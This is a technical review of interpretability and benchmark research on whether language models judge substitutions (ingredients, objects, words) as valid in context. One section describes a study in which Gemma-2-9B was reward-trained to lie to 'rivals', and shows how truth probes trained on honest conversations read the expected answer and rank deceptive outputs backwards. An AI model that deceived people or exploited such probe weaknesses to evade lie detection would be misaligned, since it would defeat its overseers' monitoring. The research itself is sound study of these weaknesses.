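Before mixing, the cosine similarity between any two of the 16 random vectors was 0. After one round of mixing, it was 0.87 between "apple" and "bird", which are neighbours on the grid, and 0.5 between "apple" and "car", which are not. That one round was enough to recover the grid.

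The post also reports switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Switching off random heads had little effect, but switching off the 32 heads that most strongly copied from the previous token reduced that share to about 30% and broke up the grid. Switching off another 32, which find an earlier use of the current word and predict what followed it, reduced the share to about 40% but left the grid intact. This suggests that the grid is partly a by-product, since it remained even when the model could no longer do the task well.

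This explanation leaves unclear why the grid appears only after many words, even though the heads copy from the start of the prompt. The post also includes no test of the weekday experiment.

If the same process operates in ordinary text, naming two ingredients side by side in a prompt could make their representations more similar, even when one can't replace the other, as in "use honey, sugar won't work".

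### Contexts that move every word differently

The experiments so far impose an artificial structure on a few words. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied the effect of broader contexts on about 1,000 words. They compared a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", with five others that directed attention to a word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated feelings or general facts. The shift for word w in context c is

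shift(w, c) = h(w, c) − h(w, neutral)

where h is the hidden state at the word. If a context added the same vector v to every word, it would leave the distance between any two words unchanged:

(honey + v) − (sugar + v) = honey − sugar

Hu and colleagues found that a change of context moved words in different directions and by different amounts. If it had moved every word identically, fixed similarity could still hold, at least for distances. The typical angle between a word's shift and the average shift was about 40 to 50 degrees. It would be zero if every word moved in the same direction and 90 degrees if the directions were random. Each context therefore had a shared effect on all the words and a separate effect on each one.

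The separate effects were partly predictable. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues measured the shifts at three depths and compared them with two properties of the words:

| Property of the word | What it predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| High average similarity to other words | a smaller shift | −0.22 to −0.32 |
| Refers to something concrete | a shift closer to the average direction | −0.21 to −0.41 |

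These relationships are consistent but weak. Even a correlation of −0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the rankings.

Models also shared some of this structure. Across 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues compared which words moved alike in each model and in Qwen2.5-32B. Agreement was greater for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning (correlation 0.78), but was not significantly correlated with model size (0.31). The researchers also used similarities between shifts in one model to predict, better than chance, how held-out words would move in another.

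These results support one part of context-shifted similarity, that context changes the distances between words. They don't test the other part, that valid substitutes come closer together, because none of the prompts described a job for the things to do.

### The dispute over letter strings

Earlier researchers who tested new orders looked only at the models' answers. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy. One kind used letters. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m".

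In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected that GPT models relied on the familiar alphabet. They rearranged between 2 and 20 of its letters, or replaced it with a list of symbols, and showed the new alphabet in the prompt. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

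Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the difficulty was counting. In a scrambled alphabet, a model may have to work out that a letter moved from position 16 to position 18, then move another letter by the same amount. They let GPT-4 write and run code, and it usually did so to find the letters' positions. With code, it solved 70 of 120 problems, about as well as people, and did equally well with a second scrambled alphabet.

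Two details weaken this reply. Lewis and Mitchell had asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the models were usually right. That makes trouble with counting a less convincing explanation for their errors on problems that need only one step. Webb and colleagues also told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it couldn't use code, but let it reason at length when it could, so the improvement might have come partly from the reasoning.

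These models are now several generations old. David and Fomin tested newer ones on a related task, which involves following an order instead of completing an analogy. Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B always gave the next day correctly in a scrambled week, without code. On questions of one to six steps, Gemma-31B was right 57% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 100% when it wrote out each step. The figures for Qwen-27B were 44% and 99%. Moving several places along an unfamiliar list is evidently hard to do in one go, as Webb and colleagues argued, but these two models could do it without code when they wrote out the steps.

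### Contexts the model has to infer

When a prompt specifies an order, the model can read the relations directly from it. But recipes rarely list which substitutes will work, so the model has to infer this from the purpose, the other ingredients and what it has learned about each candidate.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a large gap between these two situations. They gave models a random walk on a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. The hidden states of four open models represented the grid, but when it had 16 words, the models applied the rule correctly at most about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some of them exceeded 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash scored almost perfectly with the coordinates,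 but they and GPT-5 did very badly when they had to infer a grid from a walk. Newer, stronger models may do better.

In a task closer to substitution, a response that is right in one context becomes wrong in another. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, showed people and models one of four made-up words such as "baf" or "zir" and had them choose "left" or "right". After a while, every correct answer reversed without warning. Someone who realises this after one mistake can reverse their answers for the other words too, while someone who learns each word separately has to get each one wrong first.

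Models drew this general conclusion in fewer sessions than people did, although larger models did so more often than smaller ones. In the sessions where they succeeded, the middle and later layers represented the current context in a similar way for different words. Training that strengthened this shared representation made success 2.7 times as common, which suggests that the representation helps produce the inference. However, it identifies only the context and doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is valid in it. The models also received feedback after every choice, which a recipe doesn't provide.

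The effect of context may also differ between kinds of prompt. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that longer contexts changed the hidden states of Gemma-2 models in a consistent way for ordinary text and grid tasks, but not for question answering or tasks taught by a few examples. A result from scrambled weekdays may therefore not apply to advice about ingredients.

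None of these studies measured whether honey's representation moves closer to sugar's in a bread recipe and erythritol's moves closer in a low-carbohydrate dessert. A direct test would describe the recipe first, without mentioning substitutes, and then name each ingredient in the same neutral sentence. The researcher would measure how far each ingredient's hidden state is from sugar's, both at the ingredient's name and at the end of the sentence. To test whether these distances affect the model's answers, the researcher would then move an unsuitable ingredient's hidden state closer to sugar's and see whether the model starts to recommend it.

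## Whether a model marks a substitution as valid in its context

A prompt can rearrange a model's representations, for example by redefining the order of the days of the week, but the new arrangement doesn't by itself separate substitutions that work from those that don't. A validity signal would separate them, and should do so even in cases the researcher didn't use to find it.

### Two substitutions in two contexts

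The smallest useful test crosses two substitutions for sugar (honey and erythritol) with two contexts (feeding yeast and making a low-carbohydrate dessert). Suppose a model gives each substitution a score that is the same in every context, and each context a score that is the same for every substitution. It accepts a substitution when the two scores add up to more than zero. Call the scores h for honey, e for erythritol, y for yeast and d for the dessert. To get all four cases right, the model needs:

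h + y > 0 and e + d > 0 (the valid cases)

h + d < 0 and e + y < 0 (the invalid cases)

Adding the first two inequalities gives h + e + y + d > 0, and adding the other two gives h + e + y + d < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of scores works. Moving the threshold away from zero doesn't help, because the same total would have to be both more and less than twice the threshold.

Sums can still get three cases right, as in this invented example:

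| | Yeast (+1) | Dessert (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| Honey (+1) | 2, correctly accepted | −1, correctly rejected |
| Erythritol (+3) | 4, wrongly accepted | 1, correctly accepted |

An accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence of a validity signal. Rankings give a cleaner baseline, because a sum gets exactly two of the following four comparisons right unless scores tie. Honey should score above erythritol for yeast, which in a sum requires h > e, but below it for the dessert, which requires e > h. Honey should also score higher with yeast than with the dessert (y > d), and erythritol should do the reverse (d > y).

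Multiplying a value for the sweetener by a value for the context separates valid substitutions from invalid ones, which adding the values can't do. If honey and yeast each count as +1, and erythritol and the dessert each count as −1, the product is positive in the two valid cases and negative in the others. Computer scientists call this pattern an exclusive-or, meaning the label depends only on whether two yes-or-no properties differ.

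### What a successful probe would show

If the hidden state were only the sum of a substitution vector and a context vector, a linear probe's score would also be a sum of one term for each, and the probe would fail. A linear probe that gets more than half of the comparisons right on new substitutions and contexts therefore shows that the hidden state holds more than that sum. Testing on new cases rules out memorization, and the probe must be linear because a bilinear probe could multiply the two vectors itself.

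Success would not show which hypothesis is right. If context-shifted similarity is correct, a yeast recipe moves honey's vector towards sugar's but a dessert recipe doesn't, and this effect is also more than a sum. A researcher could separate the two hypotheses by comparing valid and invalid cases in which the substitute's vector is equally close to sugar's.

The combination could also be a by-product that the model never uses. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks found in 2024 that exclusive-or combinations are commonly readable in models. If a probe for one property is trained on data that never contain a second property, it may learn the exclusive-or of the two instead, and give the opposite answer when the second property appears.

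### Easier explanations to exclude

Crossing the cases stops a probe from succeeding just by recognising common substitutes, but other shortcuts remain. "Low-carbohydrate" often appears near "erythritol" in ordinary text, so a probe might detect that association instead of whether the substitution is valid. Stating the dessert's carbohydrate limit in grams, without diet terms, would make this harder.

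A related shortcut is the likelihood of the sentence. Working substitutions appear in text more often than failing ones, so a model may assign higher probability to sentences that describe valid substitutions. The test needs valid substitutions that are rare, such as crushed glucose tablets for feeding yeast, and a check that the probe predicts validity better than the sentence's probability alone.

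The third shortcut is that a probe may detect whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no" instead of whether the substitution is valid. If every question asks "Can honey replace sugar here?", the answer is "yes" whenever the substitution is valid, so the probe's results can't separate the two. Half of the questions could instead ask whether honey would ruin the recipe, which makes "no" the correct answer when the substitution is valid.

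No published study appears to have run the crossed test with things that do a job and the purposes they serve. The closest evidence comes from studies of logic, truth judgements and analogies.

### Substitutions that negation reverses

Replacing a word with a broader or narrower one can preserve the truth of a sentence in one context and not in another. Someone who has brown sugar has sugar, but someone who has sugar may not have brown sugar. Negation reverses this:

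| Replacement | "I have some ..." | "I do not have any ..." |
|---|---|---|
| "brown sugar" with "sugar" | follows | does not follow |
| "sugar" with "brown sugar" | does not follow | follows |

This is the same pattern as the crossed test. In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of such cases by inserting word pairs into many sentences. No word pair or sentence appeared in both the training and test data. They tested models that other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, both as they were and after extra training on examples with many negations.

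They also trained one probe to tell which way a sentence works, and another to tell which word in a pair is broader:

| Model | Sentence probe | Word-pair probe | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 59% | 84% | 59% |
| RoBERTa, extra training | 84% | 76% | 81% |
| BART | 70% | 64% | 61% |
| BART, extra training | 73% | 70% | 79% |

A model that judged only the word pair, without using the sentence, would be right about 60% of the time on this data. Models without extra training scored close to that, and they treated negated sentences as if they were ordinary ones. We would expect both results if the models relied on a fixed similarity between the two words, which would give each pair the same verdict in every sentence.

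The two probes don't test for a validity signal, because both could succeed on a hidden state that held only a sum of the two properties. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) comes closer to testing for one, with an intervention on a similar dataset. It reports that a BERT model trained on the task combined the word pair with the negation, at least in large parts of the data.

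Surface wording can affect a model's prediction almost as much as meaning does. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) changed the word pair and measured the effect on the prediction. In BERT, the average effect was 0.350 for changes that should have altered the answer and 0.341 for changes that should not have. For RoBERTa with extra training, the figures were 0.754 and 0.276. A test of ingredient substitutions should report both numbers, since swapping one suitable sweetener for another should not change the verdict.

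These models are years old, and "valid" here means that one sentence follows from another. The results show that a model can represent a relation between two words well and still apply it in the wrong context.

### A name in place of a description

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested swapping one expression for another that refers to the same thing, which preserves truth after some verbs but not others. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. But someone who wants to meet Yuri Gagarin may not want to meet the first person in space if she doesn't know they are the same man.

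A probe on pairs of sentences distinguished safe swaps from unsafe ones with 100% accuracy in both GPT-2-XL and BERT. But the verb alone was enough to tell them apart, because every swap was safe after "speaks" and unsafe after "wants to meet". When every sentence contained both kinds of verb, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", the correct answer depended on which verb governed the words that changed. Accuracy then fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT, where guessing would give 50%.

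The drop shows how much a single shortcut can contribute to a perfect score. It is weaker evidence about current models, which are far more capable than these two. The design also lacks a reversal like the one with honey and erythritol, because no swap was safe after "wants to meet" but unsafe after "speaks".

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a GPT-2-style model on pairs of equivalent logical expressions. A probe correctly judged whether two new expressions were equivalent 98.8% of the time when each symbol had a fixed meaning, but only 79.9% of the time when the surrounding expression could reverse a symbol's meaning. Equivalence was therefore harder, though still possible, to learn when it depended on context.

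### A combined signal that changes the answer

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a model can compute and use a crossed combination. They gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". Each model had to answer T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false, and U if the assumption doesn't settle it.

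Let p be +1 for a sentence without negation and −1 for one with it. When both sentences describe the same event, the right answer depends on the product:

relation = p(assumption) × p(claim)

A product of +1 means true and −1 means false. If the events differ, the answer is U whatever the product is.

Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Rodriguez and colleagues had applied to categories, to find the part of the hidden state that carries each variable. They then copied that part from one prompt into another. For pairs about the same event, copying the relation gave the expected answer at least 99% of the time in both models. At the end of the claim, they could also find the separate negations, with success rates of 68% to 88%. By the point where the model answers, those rates fell to between 13% and 52%, while the relation was as easy to find as before. The models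 seem to combine the two negations and pass on mainly the result.

A second variable recorded whether the events matched. When the researchers started from a prompt whose answer was U and changed both variables, the model gave the intended true or false answer in 63% to 98% of cases. When they changed only one variable, it did so in at most 12.5% of cases.

The relation did not carry over between matching and non-matching events. Copying it from a non-matching pair with the same relation should have left the answer unchanged, but the answer stayed the same in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The model may not compute the relation for non-matching events, or it may represent it differently. A signal that marks ingredient substitutions as valid could be just as limited, and work across bread recipes without representing the same thing for substitutions in a workshop.

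The invited answer could also explain the result, because "T" always meant that the polarities agreed. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that, for matching events, they can't distinguish the relation from a general decision between true and false. Wording is a less likely explanation, because the part of the hidden state they found with "did not" also worked with "never" and "failed to".

### Truth in a changing context

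Truth, like validity, is a judgement about content, but researchers have studied it much more. Negating a statement reverses whether it is true, so facts and negation form another crossed test. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on statements without negation and tested them on the negated versions. If the hidden state held only the sum of separate representations of the fact and the negation, the probe would score false negated statements above true ones.

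The probes were scored by AUROC, the share of true–false pairs that a probe ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The probes did better than guessing on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. More capable models therefore seem to represent truth more consistently across negation, though a probe can beat 0.5 and still misrank many pairs. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 even without negation, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the distinction between true and false.

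*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Facts unrelated to the conversation mostly kept their status. Adding the same vector to the hidden state could have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

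In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how a supporting document changes the direction that separates true from false. They told a model to support each statement and, separately, to refute it, with and without the document. Which of the two continuations was true depended on the facts. The "truth vector" is the hidden state before the true continuation minus the one before the false one.

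In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the vectors with and without the document were almost at right angles in the early layers and pointed in much more similar directions in the middle layers. In some cases their directions diverged again in later layers, especially when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. The document usually lengthened the vector. The ratio of squared lengths in the final layer was 1.34 for Llama with documents that agreed with its knowledge, and 0.85 for Mistral with political fact-checks.

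Relevant documents didn't always have more effect than random text. Documents that contradicted Llama's knowledge turned its vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did, but with company descriptions, random text turned it 3 to 11 degrees further than the real document did.

These measurements are weaker evidence about truth than they seem, because they would be identical if every truth label were wrong. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors, which changes neither the angle between them nor the ratio of their lengths. The measurements describe how a document changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. That still matters for substitution, because a probe relies on a fixed direction. If a recipe can turn the direction that separates "works" from "fails", a probe trained on bread could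 fail on desserts even though the model distinguishes valid from invalid substitutes in both.

### Validity mixed with plausibility

A familiar substitution may look valid whether or not it works. Logic offers a clean way to study this kind of mistake, because an argument can be valid even if its conclusion is absurd. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, since the conclusion follows from the premises. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 such arguments and crossed validity with the plausibility of the conclusion. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B:

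| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | plausible | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | implausible | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | plausible | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | implausible | 98% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, it was on average 35 percentage points more accurate when plausibility pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one. Reasoning step by step cut this gap to about 10 points.

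To look for the cause, the researchers built a validity vector by averaging the hidden states for arguments the model labelled valid and subtracting the average for those it labelled invalid. They built a plausibility vector in the same way from single statements the model labelled true or false. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the layers where they controlled the answers. The validity vector's similarity to vectors from two other yes-or-no tasks was between −0.17 and 0.13.

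Because of this overlap, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector in some of the later layers often reversed the model's classification of an argument, and the validity vector could reverse its classification of a plain statement. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the gap was about 6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in the similarity of the two vectors.

Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the gap without making the vectors significantly less similar, so overlap doesn't make the error inevitable. Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the gap directly. They subtracted the average hidden state during the plausibility task from the average during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the gap fell from 35 points to 7, while overall accuracy barely changed (81.6% to 82.2%). They added the same vector for every argument, so it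 contained no information about which arguments were valid.

Replacing sugar with honey in a low-carbohydrate dessert is like an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion, because the substitution is familiar but wrong for that dessert. If models confuse validity with plausibility here too, a vector extracted from ordinary recipes would partly represent familiarity, and adding it could make the model accept the honey. The arguments don't test this directly, since their validity depends only on their form, whereas a substitution's validity depends on facts about the ingredients.

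### A truth probe that reads the expected answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how the invited answer can mislead a probe. In his game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| Secret bit | Answer to an ally | Answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that detects the expected answer will rank the true bits backwards.

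Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, which suggests that the model still represented the truth. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

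Testing a probe on more data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Two substitution probes could likewise give the same answer for every bread recipe but different answers for the dessert.

The probe might have reached a perfect score by reading a copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. In a harder version, the model had to work the bit out. One prompt said that queue P held 74 items and queue Q held 21, and that the bit was 1 if P held fewer than Q. Other prompts reversed the rule or the quantities. The bit is then an exclusive-or of which queue is longer and which way the rule runs, so this is also a crossed test. In another version of Gemma-2-9B, which followed an instruction to deceive rivals, a linear probe did no better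 than guessing up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. A probe trained on two wordings scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two others.

So a hidden state can hold a crossed combination that a linear probe can read even when the wording is new. But all the prompts required the same simple comparison, while judging a substitute requires different knowledge for different ingredients and purposes. The probe's success also didn't show that the model used the bit. When Jayabahu added the direction from the successful probe to the hidden states of the reward-trained Gemma, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

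### Analogies that depend on their sentences

Researchers usually test four-word analogies without any context. Ngo, Afantenos and colleagues (2026), in *FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy*, argue that the sentences around the words can decide whether an analogy holds. Petal is to flower as leaf is to tree, because petals are parts of flowers and leaves are parts of trees. But in "Decomposed leaves provide a fertilizer for the trees", the leaves help the trees, while in "Infected petals imperil the life-span of the flowers", the petals harm the flowers. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the analogy does not hold between these uses.

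Context can also create an analogy. "Leaves are to trees as lentils are to humans" makes little sense alone, but it works if the leaves provide fertiliser for trees and the lentils furnish humans with protein. Ngo and colleagues made this precise with FrameNet, a database of situations, called frames, and the roles in them. Providing fertiliser and furnishing protein are both ways of supplying something, so "leaves" and "lentils" have the same role, as do "trees" and "humans".

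Their dataset pairs each phrase with the word that introduces its frame, such as "provide" or "furnish". Two pairs form a valid analogy if their phrases have the same role in the same frame. Within a frame, having the same role is an equivalence relation, as substitution is when the purpose and context stay fixed. The researchers trained a small network on about 6 million examples to tell valid analogies from invalid ones, using embeddings of the words and phrases. They used its classifications to assign roles to new phrases, and report better results than earlier systems.

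The network learned validity from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that a language model represents validity without that training. The dataset also compares phrases only within one frame, and doesn't put the same two phrases in contexts where the correct label changes. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) comes closer in format. It uses a language model to rate how similar two sentences are with respect to a stated condition, such as the number of people or an animal's posture, so the same pair can receive different ratings under different conditions.

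Neither dataset asks whether one thing can do another's job. Leaves and lentils have corresponding roles, but they aren't substitutes.

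## Behavioural tests with objects and ingredients

Researchers can study substitution more directly by asking a model for a substitute and checking whether it would work. These tests need no access to hidden states, so researchers can run them on closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude.

Many behavioural tests are about affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for someone. You can dry your feet with a towel, for example, but not with a pair of glasses. Two objects are functionally equivalent for a task when both make it possible, even if nobody would normally think of them together.

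Psychologists disagree about how people find new uses for objects. *Flexible Tool Selection through Low-dimensional Attribute Alignment of Vision and Language* (2025) describes one theory in which people reason about physical properties, and another in which they rely on stored actions. The same question arises for language models. A model might infer that a coin can turn a screw from the fact that it is thin and rigid, or it might repeat an example from its training data.

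### Carrying water in a swimming cap

To make remembered uses less helpful, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems in which the usual tool is missing. Each offers one object that would work but has no connection with the usual tool, two that are associated with the tool but wouldn't work, and one that is irrelevant. In one problem, the task is to transport water without a glass:

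| Option | Type |
|---|---|
| swimming cap | works, but unrelated to a glass |
| plate | associated with a glass |
| fork | associated with a glass |
| rubber bands | irrelevant |

A model that chose the object that goes best with a glass would pick the plate. To pick the swimming cap, it has to identify that an upturned cap, like a glass, can carry water because it is watertight and hollow.

When asked to assess each option before choosing, GPT-4o picked the cap in all ten attempts and GPT-3.5 picked it in one. GPT-3.5 sometimes mentioned the right property but drew the wrong conclusion, writing that the cap "is designed to keep water out rather than hold it in".

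In a second experiment, 296 people took part. Some of them saw a harder version with nine options, four of them associated with the usual tool and four irrelevant. Accuracy fell for people and for every model:

| | Four options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% |

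Random guessing would score 25% with four options and 11% with nine. Rejecting everything associated with the usual tool and guessing among the rest would score 50% and 20%. The two older models scored about 50% with four options. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than this strategy in both versions, so they must have used some information about which objects suit the task.

When GPT-4o assessed the options one by one, its score on the four-option version rose to 86.0%, not significantly below the human score. This method didn't help with every problem. In the first experiment, 80% of people chose a ruler to cut a cucumber into cubes, but both GPT models usually chose a peeler and rejected the ruler as too blunt. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that the ability of a thin, hard edge to cut soft food may be hard to learn from text.

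All four models are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published results on these problems for newer ones. The problems also don't test whether a model changes its answer with the context. A researcher could test this by keeping the options the same and changing the goal. For example, if the options include a saucepan and a saw, the model should choose the saucepan to hammer a nail and the saw to cut a plank.

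### From the right object to the right part

Choosing a suitable object doesn't show that a model knows why the object is suitable. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked models to name the part of the object that would perform the task and explain how to use it. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. A model that suggests the key but would use its rounded end has misidentified the part.

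They first used GPT-5.2 to build a knowledge base of 3,816 household objects. The model divided each object into parts, listed each part's properties, and then listed what those properties make possible, giving about 157,000 affordances. Properties include temporary states, so the same object can have different uses. For example, an empty vacuum bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.

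Each affordance also has conditions, which makes the knowledge base unusually close to a record of context-specific validity. The conditions cover three things:

- what someone must do to the object first, such as breaking glass to get a sharp edge
- what the surroundings must provide, such as a light source if the glass is to focus light
- what the other object must be like, such as softer than glass if the glass is to cut it

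The researchers started each test question with an affordance and had GPT-5.2 describe a situation in which it would be the best solution. They then added between 3 and 12 other objects, leaving out any that a language model judged to be a better choice. This produced about 14,000 tasks.

The ten models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3-70B and Ministral-3-14B. On average, they chose the right object 51.5% of the time, but the right object and part only 19.1% of the time. The benchmark has no comparable percentage for naming the right property and mechanism. Instead, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and only for answers with the right object and part. "Physical grounding" in the table is its rating of whether the explanation relied on the part's real properties:

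| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Physical grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 2.97 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 2.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.27 |
| Average of all ten | 51.5% | 19.1% | 3.20 |

Qwen3-32B found the right part most often, but GPT-5.2's explanations of its correct choices were rated higher. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, because each model was rated on a different set of tasks. Explanations scored lowest, averaging 2.80, on the third kind of condition, what the other object must be like. Models often proposed a plausible action without checking that it would work on the particular object.

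The drop from 51.5% to 19.1% is less severe than it looks. When the models found the right object, they also chose the right part more than one time in three. Guessing the part would have been right about one time in seven, because objects in the knowledge base have about seven parts on average.

People also found the task hard. Ten people with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of the tasks. They chose the right object 45.0% of the time, and both the right object and the right part 14.6% of the time. Qian and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the effort of comparing long written lists of parts and properties. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks physical knowledge.

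The tasks also accept only one answer, although other objects might work. When a model's answer was marked wrong, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the official answer over it more than 95% of the time, but it had been given the benchmark's reasons for the official answer. People were less convinced, rating the official answers 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

Models did worse on uses that were rare in the knowledge base, as we would expect if they partly rely on uses they have read about. Rarity affected people less. Surprisingly, models did better when the other objects had similar affordances to the right one. They may infer from several sharp objects in a list that the task requires something sharp.

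### Substitutions from recipe comments

The same ingredient can also have different functions in different dishes. *A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions* (Kim, Venkataramanan and Sheth, 2025) gives the example of eggs, which bind a cake. Tofu can replace them in scrambled eggs, but a cake needs a substitute that binds.

Recipe1MSubs, the main benchmark for ingredient substitution, comes from cooks' comments on recipe websites. Fatemi, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Substitute Ingredients in Recipes*, searched the comments for words such as "instead" and "substitute". They kept phrases that named exactly two ingredients, only one of which was in the recipe, and recorded the other as its replacement. The dataset has about 70,000 substitutions, each linked to a recipe, with 10,747 set aside for testing.

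The usual score is the share of cases in which a system's first suggestion matches the recorded one. Fatemi and colleagues compared their own system, GISMo, with a simple lookup table. For each ingredient, the table suggests whatever commenters most often used to replace it in the training data, and it ignores the recipe. GISMo is a specialised network that takes the recipe's other ingredients into account. Senath, Athukorala and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Ingredient Substitution in Food Recipes*, later tested language models on the same data:

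| System | Information about the recipe | First suggestion matched |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | none | 18.1% |
| GISMo | its ingredients | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no extra training | its title | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on substitutions | its title | 22.0% |

The lookup table, which has no information about what any ingredient does, beat every language model that hadn't been trained on the comments. The best model that had been trained on them beat the table by only about four percentage points. A system can therefore do fairly well on this benchmark just by picking popular replacements.

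GISMo also depended heavily on pairs from its training data. Fatemi and colleagues scored each case as 100 divided by the recorded substitute's rank in the system's list, so first place scored 100 and second place scored 50. GISMo averaged 46.5 for pairs that appeared in its training data with a different recipe, but only 5.8 for new pairs. The lookup table scored 43.0 for the first group and almost zero for the second.

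Similarity alone predicted substitutions poorly. Senath and colleagues built a system that retrieved the ingredients whose vectors were most similar to the original's and had a language model choose from them. Its first suggestion matched only 6.0% of the time. The direction of a substitution also mattered, as GISMo did slightly worse when Fatemi and colleagues randomly swapped the original and the replacement during training. They note that a cook might replace the sugar in a cake with applesauce to make it healthier, but would be unlikely to do the reverse.

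### Why more of the recipe didn't help

If models used the recipe well, giving them more of it should improve their suggestions. Senath and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases with two models that had no extra training:

| Information in the prompt | Llama-2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient only | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Ingredient and title | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Ingredient and ingredient list | 9.3% | 10.2% |
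| Ingredient, title and ingredient list | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Ingredient, title and instructions | 6.5% | 6.8% |

Both models did best with the title alone and worst with the cooking instructions. With 1,000 cases, a score near 10% has a margin of error of about two points either way, so chance could explain the order of the first four rows, but it is less likely to explain the drop with the instructions.

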